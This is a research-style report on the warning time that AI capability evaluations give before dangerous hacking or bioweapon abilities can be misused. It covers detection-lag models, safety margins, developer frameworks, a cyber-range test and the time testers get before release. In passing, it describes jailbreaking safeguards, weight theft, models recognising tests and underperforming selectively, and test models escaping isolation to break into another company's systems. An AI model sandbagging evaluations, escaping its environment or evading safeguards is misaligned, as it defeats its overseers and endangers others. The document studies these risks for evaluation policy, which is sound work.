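# How Much Warning AI Capability Evaluations Give Before Dangerous Abilities Can Be Used

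## What the warning interval is and when it starts and ends

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. This report covers evaluations of abilities that could cause serious harm, especially breaking into computer networks and helping people make biological or chemical weapons. AI developers run these tests on their own models. The British government also runs them through its AI Security Institute, and the US government through a small centre in the Commerce Department. One purpose of the tests is to give warning. If a test finds that a model can plan an attack on a power grid, the developer can hold the model back, and grid operators can fix their systems before attackers get a similar model. The length of the warning depends on which events mark its start and end, and on who is being warned.

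### What a test measures

Most testing takes one of four forms, which the AI Security Institute described in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Automated question sets check whether a model can instruct and troubleshoot in a given field. Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal, such as finding a "flag" that the testers have hidden on a target computer. In red teaming, experts spend time trying to get dangerous help from the model. Uplift studies compare people who do a task using the model with people who have only other resources, such as internet search. A quick automated round takes one or two weeks, including the report, and the deepest rounds take several weeks, so a finding can arrive well after the testers first get the model. The institute describes a result as a snapshot of one system and considers the science too immature to certify any model as safe.

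In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls a skill dangerous only if it weakens a real constraint on a credible path to harm. Many impressive skills don't meet that test. In Musheno's account, a particular harm becomes feasible for an actor who has enough money, expertise, materials and access, and a model can supply part of what is missing. For example, a model can explain uranium enrichment but can't supply centrifuges, so it may bring a state with a nuclear industry closer to being able to cause harm while barely helping an amateur. A warning interval therefore always applies to one ability and one kind of attacker.

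Developers usually write down a capability threshold, the level of ability at which they will act. One company sets its "critical" threshold for hacking partly at "meaningful uplift to a low-skilled actor's ability to identify and exploit major vulnerabilities". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which quotes that wording, scored the company 0% on putting its risk tolerance into numbers. When a threshold is defined in words, it is partly a matter of judgement when a model crosses it and the warning interval starts.

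What a test finds also depends on how hard the testers try. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. Testers reword prompts, adjust settings, train the model further on the task, get around its refusals, and build a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools and work over many steps. Attackers can do all of this too, with more time and with techniques that were unknown when the test was run. The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers got a model to do and what a determined user can later get it to do. The AI Security Institute acknowledged that it had "a long way to go" before it could say it was eliciting the most a model can do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) attributes shallow elicitation partly to the short time that outside testers get.

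Safeguards such as trained refusals, input and output filters, monitoring and account bans stand between a model's dangerous ability and its misuse. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, defines an ability as a potential and distinguishes it from actual harm, which also depends on the setting, the user's intent and any filtering. Most safeguards work only while the developer controls access to the model, as it does with a closed model, which people use through the developer's own service. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learned in training. Its developer cannot ban a user or recall the copies, as the AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and users can often train the refusals away with little effort. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk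 Management Framework* (2026) therefore has testers judge such a model by what a well-resourced user could extract from it through further training, however it behaves at release.

### Six dates

For a given ability and a given attacker there are six dates to keep track of:

1. A trained model has the ability.
2. A test shows it.
3. The people who must respond learn of the result.
4. The developer releases the model.
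5. The attacker can use the ability.
6. Someone first sees misuse.

This is the order one would hope for, but nothing guarantees it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that unexpected capabilities often come to light only after deployment, in which case the test that finds them comes after the release. A thief who copies the model from the developer's servers can use it before the release. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe a similar chain, from development through diffusion and use to a first harm and its wider impact. Their chain doesn't include testing the model or reporting the result, the two steps that make up a warning.

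The warning interval runs from the day a test shows a dangerous ability to the first day a malicious actor could use it. If use becomes possible first, the interval is negative.

The interval could also be defined to start earlier or end later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern from the moment it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it. That seems right as a view of risk, but an ability gives no warning until someone finds it, so the interval has to start with the test. Ending the interval at the first known misuse would make the tests appear to give more warning than they do, because attackers hide, investigators are slow, and a group that is able to attack may prefer to wait for months.

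The definition also leaves out harm that doesn't require a malicious actor. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal hacking tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. CSIS treats this as a case of dangerous ability and loss of control appearing at the same time. No interval between warning and use would have helped, because the harm happened during the test.

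Who gets the warning also matters. In an order of 2 June 2026, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump told US agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists criticised this arrangement in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) for lacking any outside check. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) in September. By November the Commerce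 Department's AI safety centre had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

The developer's warning interval starts with the test result, but the public's starts only when somebody publishes that result, which may be much later or never. Officials can have weeks of warning about a model while the people who run a hospital's computers have none.

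### Forecasts and the adaptation buffer

A forecast concerns an ability that no model has yet, whereas an evaluation finds one that a model already has. Good forecasts would give more time, and some evidence suggests they are possible on a small scale. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tracked small language models during training to detect the internal mechanism that comes before a particular ability. Across 80 runs, the ability appeared at about 1.19 times the training step at which the mechanism did, which gave notice of roughly 15% of the training run. By the paper's own account, the method has not been shown to work on frontier models, the most capable of their day. It also needs a known precursor, and nobody has named one for abilities such as planning a network intrusion.

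Some developers set a test's warning score below the real threshold, at a point where they estimate the model is still some months, or some amount of training compute, away from it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes these safety buffers as present practice, meant to give the developer time to prepare. If the estimate is right, the warning interval starts before the dangerous ability exists.

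The adaptation buffer is related to the warning interval and easy to confuse with it. Helen Toner coined the term in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* for the time between frontier models gaining an ability and widely available models matching them. Toner argues that any fixed level of ability gets cheaper over time. The first model that can help a novice hack a power grid may need a world-class computing cluster, but within a couple of years an equally capable model may run on a gaming chip. Keeping such an ability out of circulation permanently would therefore take increasingly intrusive controls. Toner proposes using this time to build defences instead, such as hardened infrastructure, screening of DNA orders and stocks of protective equipment. The buffer can be lengthened by delaying wide availability or by seeing the ability coming sooner.

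The warning interval ends when the first malicious actor can use the ability, whereas the buffer lasts until the ability is widely available. One capable group may be able to use it long before the general public can, so the warning interval can be only a few days even when the buffer is long.

### The quickest route

An attacker does not need the exact model that testers flagged. The three main ways to get the same ability are to misuse the closed model, typically by jailbreaking it (writing prompts that get round its safeguards), to steal the weights or wait for someone to leak them, and to wait for an open-weight model that can do as much. Bernardi and colleagues give an example of a leak in which Meta's Llama model was online for anyone to download one week after the company began giving it to researchers on request. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) adds distillation (training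 a copy on the original's answers), access bought through intermediaries, and rival companies' releases.

The attacker takes whichever comes first. Commey writes this as

$$T_i = \min_j T_{ij},$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the time that actor $i$ needs to get a good enough model by route $j$. If each route has a constant chance of opening in any given week, independently of the others, the rates add up. Two routes that would each take a year on average then take six months on average between them. Adding a route shortens the expected interval even if all the old routes stay as slow as they were.

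Commey also distinguishes having a model from using it. A very large open-weight model is of little use to someone without the hardware to run it, so for that person the relevant date comes some time after the download.

The warning interval is then

$$W = \min(T_{\text{closed}},\, T_{\text{stolen}},\, T_{\text{open}}) - D - m.$$

Here $D$ is the day of detection, each $T$ is the day on which a route opens *for the model that the testers flagged*, and $m$ is the time by which weak testing delayed detection. The last term is needed because the $T$s are not the true dates of first use. If they were, including $m$ would count the same delay twice. If the testers missed three months' worth of ability, a model three months older could already do what they have just discovered, and every route to that ability opened about three months before the corresponding $T$.

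In an invented example, a developer's test detects a dangerous hacking ability in a model on 1 March. On 15 April, the developer releases the model with safeguards and keeps its weights private. Nobody steals the weights, but users break the safeguards on 29 April, and an open-weight model with the same ability appears on 15 October.

| Route | Opens on | Interval | Opens on, if testers missed three months | Interval |
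|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, safeguards broken | 29 April | about 2 months | 29 January | about −1 month |
| Open-weight equivalent | 15 October | about 7.5 months | 15 July | about 4.5 months |

With perfect testing, the warning interval is two months. It would be 7.5 months only if the safeguards on the closed model had held. If the developer kept the result to itself until release day, the public had 14 days of warning. If someone had copied the weights on 20 March, the interval would have been 19 days regardless of the release plan.

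A warning interval of minus one month means that an older model, on the market since mid-January, could already do the task for anyone who gave it better prompts or a better scaffold than the testers had tried. By the time the testers reported the ability, a skilled attacker could have been using it for a month. Toner allows for a similar case, in which a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

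The subtraction is only an approximation because it assumes that ability grows steadily and that developers release models at a steady pace, whereas real releases come in jumps. Also, nobody knows $m$ at the time. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024), a theoretical model of testing, calls the delay in spotting a crossed threshold the threshold monitoring lag. In one of its scenarios, a model appears safe after limited testing and then receives its first minor complaints, which suggests that the risk is higher than it looks and that the lag may be large.

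### The argument that evaluations warn in time

People who rely on evaluations as an early warning need four premises:

1. Tests detect a dangerous ability before anyone can misuse it.
2. The model that the testers examine is as able as the one that attackers will use.
3. Release, spread and uptake take time.
4. That time is enough to respond.

These are not fully independent. In the example, the testers were first to find the ability in the new model, but the warning still came a month late because attackers could get more out of an old model than the testers had. "As able" therefore has to cover the tools, further training and computing time that attackers will use, as well as the model itself. Detection is also harder because models increasingly tell tests apart from real use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that dangerous abilities could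 therefore go unnoticed before deployment.

Few people dispute that capabilities take some time to spread. The AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on hacking. But that delay protects nobody if people can already misuse the closed model, so a claimed warning interval has to hold for the fastest route to misuse rather than the average one.

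Whether the time is enough depends on the people responding. Commey considers a common plan in which chosen defenders get the model early and everyone else gets it later. Under this plan, the defenders must finish putting protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose defenders need six months on average, the early-access period also lasts six months, and adversaries need about 1.05 years on average, which is Commey's baseline assumption, not a measurement. If the waiting times are random in the way described above, the defenders finish in time only about 52% of the time. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, doubt that early access alone gives defenders even that chance. A hospital or water utility that receives a powerful model still needs staff who can supervise it, money, and a way to install fixes without interrupting service.

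## When an evaluation first detects a dangerous ability

Testers have limited time and can't try everything, so they usually notice a dangerous ability some time after a model first has it. This delay matters because people who rely on evaluations for early warning assume that a test will detect the ability before anyone can misuse it. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, by Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, works out mathematically what determines the delay. The paper uses no data from real tests, but it identifies which kinds of testing effort shorten the delay and which don't.

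### How testing effort affects the delay

Bova, Di Stefano and Han put all dangerous abilities on one scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in their examples. At time $t$ the most dangerous AI system is at level $y_t$, which nobody can observe directly. Testers run tests for different levels and report the highest level at which any test succeeded. A test for a level above $y_t$ never succeeds, so there are no false alarms. The chance that a test for a level $y$ below $y_t$ succeeds depends on $r(y)$, the sensitivity of the tests at that level, which is higher where testers have put in more work.

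Suppose a government wants to know when AI passes level $y^*$. Once that has happened, the probability that the tests have still not shown it is

$$P(\text{missed}) = \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

The integral adds up the tests' sensitivity between the threshold and the system's true level. Tests for levels below the threshold add nothing to it, however sensitive they are.

If the sensitivity is the same number $k$ at every level, and danger grows by $v$ levels a year, the testers notice the crossing $1/(kv)$ years late on average. (This holds exactly only if the scale has no top.) Faster progress shortens the delay, but the system is still $1/k$ levels past the threshold on average when the testers notice. Since this overshoot doesn't depend on speed, only better tests reduce it.

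The examples compare two testers, one four times as sensitive as the other. Danger rises one level per time step, and the threshold is level 5 except in the last row.

| Where the tests are good | Thorough tester: average delay, chance of a miss | Weaker tester: average delay, chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| At every level | 0.5 steps, almost none | 1.5 steps, just under 10% |
| Only up to level 6 | just under 0.5 steps, about 10% | 1.27 steps, 40% |
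| Only below the threshold | about 1 step, over 80% | about 1 step, over 80% |

The weaker tester's average delay is shorter in the second row only because the average covers just the crossings that the tester detects, and many of the late detections have become misses. The last row is worrying because thoroughness barely helps there. Both testers have good tests for levels that AI passed long ago, but almost none for the levels that matter.

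Competition could make real testing resemble that last row. In one simulation, developers fund tests generously at first, then cut back as commercial pressure grows. For a while the estimates follow the true level closely. Then the AI systems' abilities exceed what the well-funded tests can measure, and the estimates fall behind just past the threshold, after years of good results have led people to trust the tests. Bova and his co-authors recommend dividing a testing budget between tests for the levels models are reaching now and harder tests for levels no model has reached.

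The results show how delay depends on effort, but they can't be converted into dates because a time step has no fixed length. If a step were six months, the delays in the first row would be three and nine months. The three researchers looked at published evaluations by two testing organisations, Apollo Research and METR, and concluded that they could not work out real sensitivities from them. In the formula, every miss is also due to chance, but Bova and his co-authors acknowledge that a model that detects it is being assessed may underperform selectively.

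### Whether milder abilities come first

Testing only for the dangerous ability will nearly always detect it somewhat late. Developers therefore also test for precursors, milder abilities they expect a model to show earlier. For example, a model might be able to exploit known software flaws before it can discover new ones. If testers find the precursor, the developer has time to prepare for the dangerous ability.

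*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) calls the assumptions behind using precursor abilities as a warning unjustifiable. Precursors have to exist and be measurable, and testers have to find them before the dangerous ability arrives. There may be no precursor to measure if both abilities appear together, which could happen if a third factor produces both, such as a better training method or a better way of prompting an existing model. Even if there is a precursor, testers will miss it if the gap between the two abilities is smaller than expected and a model gains both between one round of tests and the next.

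For misuse, however, Barnett and Thiergart concede that thorough tests of the finished model could find a dangerous ability before release, even if it appeared suddenly. The developer could then add safeguards or withhold the model. This works only if testers are better than attackers at drawing out what the model can do, and if nobody steals the weights in the meantime. Barnett and Thiergart consider both conditions hard to meet. They think testers can probably outperform amateurs but perhaps not a state. Their objection is therefore stronger against forecasts about the next model than against tests of the one a developer has just trained.

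Another reply is to use the safety buffers described earlier, which trigger the alarm at a lower score on the same test and so don't need a separate kind of precursor.

### What a margin is worth in months

If testers set their warning score $b$ points below the level they consider dangerous, and the best models improve by $v$ points a year, the margin gives $b/v$ years of warning.

Two delays come off this. If the testers run their tests every $\Delta$ years, a model can pass the warning score the day after one round and go unnoticed until the next. And if the tests have limited sensitivity $k$, the alarm comes $1/(kv)$ years late on average, as in the calculation above. With bad luck in the timing of the tests, the notice is therefore roughly

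$$\frac{b}{v} - \frac{1}{kv} - \Delta.$$

A margin smaller than $1/k$ points gives no notice on average, even with continuous testing. By the same reasoning, the chance that the alarm sounds before the model reaches the dangerous level is $1 - e^{-kb}$. The two testers in the table have sensitivities of 2 and 0.5. With a margin of two levels, the thorough tester would sound the alarm in time in about 98% of cases and the weaker one in about 63%.

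The Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score and can be used to estimate $v$ roughly. In September 2026, Epoch found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a margin of 7 points gives six months of warning. If testers run their tests every three months, the warning may be only three months.

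However, models don't improve smoothly. In November 2026, Epoch reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the average speed, gaining five points takes a little over four months, so this one release would have used up most of the 7-point margin and left about seven weeks.

The speed is also uncertain. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*), and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. A gain of five points in those 67 days is a rate of about 27 points a year, at which a 7-point margin lasts three months. Two releases are too few to establish a new trend, but someone deciding in November whether to rely on the margin would not have known which speed to use.

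The index measures general ability, and nobody has set a danger level on it. For hacking, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. If a developer had set its alarm at half the dangerous time horizon, the expected warning would have fallen from eight months to under five between the two estimates, even with the same alarm and test.

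### The margins developers have set

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic set its margin at a factor of six in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. It meant its warning tests to trigger while a model was still that far from the dangerous ability. Anthropic promised to test again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements made after training.

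Suppose, for illustration, that effective compute grows tenfold a year. A sixfold increase then takes about nine months and a fourfold increase about seven. If Anthropic had relied on the fourfold rule alone, a model could have passed the warning level just after one test, and the next test would have come about seven months later, leaving about two of the nine months.

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024) set a target of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (draft, December 2023) had the shortest interval of the three, requiring a test at every doubling of effective compute. Barnett and Thiergart note that the early Anthropic and Google DeepMind policies explicitly relied on a safety buffer, while OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's next version relied on one implicitly.

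Later versions contain fewer such numbers. In October 2024 Anthropic extended its testing interval from three months to six, and since a rewrite in February 2026 its policy has centred on risk reports that it publishes every three to six months. Google DeepMind dropped its fixed intervals in 2025. It now sets an "alert threshold" for each danger, meant to go off if a model might reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. This rule is sensible because it ties the margin to the testing interval, but its reliability depends on how accurately the company estimates its models' rate of improvement. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the dangerous level, and it sped up its work on safeguards in response.

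OpenAI's 2025 framework has no fixed interval in compute either. It has two levels, High and Critical, and reaching High can serve as a warning of Critical. OpenAI counts a model as Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

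OpenAI first treated a model as High for hacking in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, it said it could not rule out that the model was Critical. The gap between the two levels therefore gave at most about seven months' warning. According to its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI has also added a test that can block a new model from internal use, but the test checks whether the model behaves as intended (its alignment), not how well it can hack.

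METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes a margin for future progress in its conclusions. In its November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it also considered models that OpenAI might develop over the following six months, extending the trend in time horizons to estimate what they could do. Unlike an ordinary test result, such a conclusion applies only for a set period, and it can become outdated sooner if progress speeds up.

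### Zero Energy and the jump between two releases

AISI uses simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether models can carry out a whole attack. Its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak route that AISI had planted for models to find.

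A model started on a computer with hacking tools and network access but no passwords. The company's accounts and machines were divided into three domains for corporate work, management and research, with protections such as encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated machine for administrators. AISI told the model to recover the stored, scrambled form of the main administrator password in the research domain, and gave it no further guidance (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

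| Model | Released | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | in no attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra had a twelfth run, but an unrelated fault in the computing infrastructure cut it short. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Even 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 78%, but that is high enough for an attacker who can try again. AISI saw both Astra models form hypotheses, test them with experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier ranges. It concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating.

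Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack on a comparable network. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cautions that the results don't reflect what the models do in public use. Automated security software was running, but no security team was watching or responding. A mistake in the router's settings let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, giving them a foothold AISI hadn't intended. According to Zorz, AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked security fixes from September 2026 onwards.

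Other conditions may have made the test harder or had an unclear effect on its difficulty. The models had no internet access. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, so there was less to search but also fewer ways to break in. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and it thinks that better scaffolds, larger budgets or a person steering the model could improve the results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the result "a floor, not a ceiling".

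The most important result in the table for early warning is the jump from a July model that failed every time to a model released in September that succeeded in every completed run. If AISI had decided in advance to raise the alarm at a 20% success rate, well short of reliable hacking, it would have had no advance warning, because the first released OpenAI model in the test to reach 20% was the September model. A safety margin gives warning only if it is larger than the jump from one tested model to the next. The real difference in ability was probably smaller than these results suggest, since AISI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, the July model, might have succeeded with more time, a larger token budget or different prompts.

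Jumps like this are expected when a test gives credit only for complete attacks. If an attack has 50 steps and each has to work the first time, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack about once in 200 tries. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 60% of the time. Real models can retry a failed step, so these numbers are only illustrative, but a modest improvement in each skill can turn near-certain failure into frequent success.

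Tests of separate skills by the security company Irregular are consistent with this. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on individual network attack tasks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The score rose from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, and from 51% to 52% on evading detection. The precursors that Barnett and Thiergart doubted did appear first in this case, since GPT-5.6 Sol already had most of the component skills. But its high scores on those skills gave little indication of when a model would be able to combine them.

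A warning test would work better if it counted the steps of an attack that a model completes, because this would show partial progress. Testing versions of a model during training would also help. AISI has seen a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solve a range that no model had solved before, so ability can jump between versions of what the public knows as a single model.

The two testers also reached different conclusions about GPT-6 Astra's abilities. Irregular found that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, whereas AISI saw it break into a network that the institute had hardened. Both findings can be correct because the targets and conditions differed. But a government with only Irregular's results might have concluded that the model was not close to the Critical level.

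Zero Energy was also late for one of the two models, GPT-6 Astra, which had been on sale for 89 days when AISI announced its results on 1 December. According to Constantin, the institute tested the other model, GPT-6.2 Astra, from 10 to 13 November, before it was on sale. OpenAI published that model's safety report on 17 November. The useful warning about GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's statement before the release that it could not rule out the Critical level. A developer that acts when it can no longer rule out a danger gets more time than one that waits for a demonstration, but it will also act on some false alarms.

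The institute had expected the range to last much longer. Constantin quotes its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, saying that the models "blew through" the new tests at the first attempt. At their average rate of progress, the best models gain about six points on the Epoch index in the five months it takes to build such a test, so a test aimed at today's frontier will be too easy by the time it is finished. Testers then have good tests for levels that models have passed and little to detect the next one, as in the last row of the earlier table.

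### OpenAI's notice on biology

In one case, a developer announced a dangerous ability in advance. On 18 June 2025, OpenAI published *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, which said that the company expected its coming models to reach the High level in biology. At that level, a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. On 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry.

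The June notice gave 29 days of warning. OpenAI had given an earlier warning in its February 2025 safety report on a research tool called deep research. In that report, OpenAI described its models as on the cusp of being able to help novices in this way and said it expected them to reach that ability soon. Counting from that report, the warning was 142 days.

On 17 July, OpenAI said that it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice to cause severe biological harm, and that it was applying the High safeguards as a precaution. The date therefore marks when OpenAI stopped assuming that the model was below the threshold. The ability itself may have appeared later, or earlier without being noticed. The June forecast may also have been easier than it looks, since a company a month from a launch usually has the new model in testing.

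OpenAI could give notice only about its own models. On 22 May 2025, almost four weeks before OpenAI's June announcement, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help with such weapons. The two companies' thresholds differ in wording but concern much the same danger. A public health agency that first heard of the problem from OpenAI in June therefore learned of it after a model that might be able to help was already on the market.

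## The time between training and release

When OpenAI gave its warning about biology in June 2025, it was probably already testing the new model. Every developer has a period like this, when its staff can use a model but the public can't. Unless safeguards hold up well after release, a test of a closed model can't give much more warning than this period allows. The test can't find an ability before some version of the model has it, and once the model is released, anyone who gets round the safeguards can misuse that ability.

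A model goes through several stages before its general release. In pretraining, it learns from a very large amount of text and other data. Further training then teaches it to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools, which can bring out dangerous abilities that the pretrained model did not show. Staff start using early versions for their own work, which is called internal deployment. Outside testers also get access, usually near the end. The developer may then release the model to chosen partners before the general release, when anyone can sign up. These stages overlap. For example, OpenAI's outside red-teamers tested snapshots of GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, although the model went on sale on 13 May.

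Developers announce exact release dates, and they often give the dates of outside testing in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. But they rarely say when internal deployment began. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a 2025 paper on the EU's AI law, says only that Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 "appear" to have been in internal use before release. The date pretraining ended usually becomes public through leaks, if at all.

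### Dates for ten models

For each model, the table shows the earliest step that has a public date. The GPT-4 and o1 figures come from *How useful is the information you get*, a post drafted by Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research and edited by his colleague Anders. Most of the testing dates come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen.

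| Model | Earliest dated step | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, about August 2022 | March 2023 | about 7 months |
| GPT-4o | Outside red-teaming, early March 2024 | 13 May 2024 | about 2.5 months |
| o1-preview | First reports of the method, November 2023 | 12 September 2024 | about 10 months |
| GPT-5 | Outside testing, 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Outside testing, 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 7 days |
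| Claude Opus 4.5 | Outside testing, 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside testing, 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal deployment, 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 (limited) | 42 days |
| GPT-5.5 | Report that pretraining was over, late March 2026 | 23 April 2026 | about 1 month |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's finding on hacking, 6 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 (limited) | 28 days |

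Most of the rows measure different things, so the apparent steep decline in the last column may be misleading. Sonnet 4.5's seven days are counted from the day the British institute got access to an early version, which Anthropic's staff must have had before then. The ten months for o1 are counted from reports of a research method known as Q*, so they show how long OpenAI worked on an idea before selling a product based on it. A finished o1 may have existed for only a small part of that time.

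Only GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 can be compared directly, because both rows start from the end of pretraining. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). For GPT-5.5, the evidence is a leaked memo. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* relayed a report that OpenAI had finished pretraining a model code-named Spud and that Altman expected a strong model in "a few weeks". Spud became GPT-5.5. Paying ChatGPT users got it on 23 April and developers got it a day later, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026). The gap was at least a month, and may have been longer because pretraining may have ended some time before the memo. It had still probably shrunk a good deal in three years, at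 least at OpenAI.

Competition is the usual explanation for a short gap between training and release. GPT-5.5 came out six weeks after GPT-5.4. In *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, Goldman (2026) took this as a sign of fierce competition among the leading companies. But frequent releases don't prove that the gap is short. A company with several models in preparation could launch one every six weeks even if each took seven months to go from training to release.

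In the spring of 2026 developers began to hold back the models that worried them most, so one model can have several release dates. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. In June it released one underlying model both as Claude Fable 5, for general use, and as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for what it described as a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks. At launch it limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

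### How long outside testers get

Most outside testers get a model for about a week, according to miclchen's compilation, which Claude Opus 4.6 researched and miclchen spot-checked and corrected. METR's reports confirm two of the main entries: METR received GPT-4.5 a week before release and GPT-5 four weeks before.

| Model | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (September 2024) | METR | 6 days |
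| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | about 1 week |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks of testing |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | AISI, Apollo Research | under 1 week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days |
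| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

In seven of the ten cases the testers had eight days or less, and they had no more time in the 2026 cases than in those from 2024. The list includes only models for which somebody disclosed how long the testers had, so it may not be typical. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. METR had four weeks with GPT-5, which is exactly 20 working days if its access lasted until release, but it did its testing in three weeks.

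Testers with less than about three weeks can try simple prompts and existing tests, but they usually can't design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or repeat failed runs, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Apollo received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and gave no formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop. METR had six days to test o1-preview, which was based on a method that OpenAI had been working on for at least ten months.

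Longer access also has a drawback. A developer may keep training the model while outsiders test it, so the version they examine early on may differ from the one customers get.

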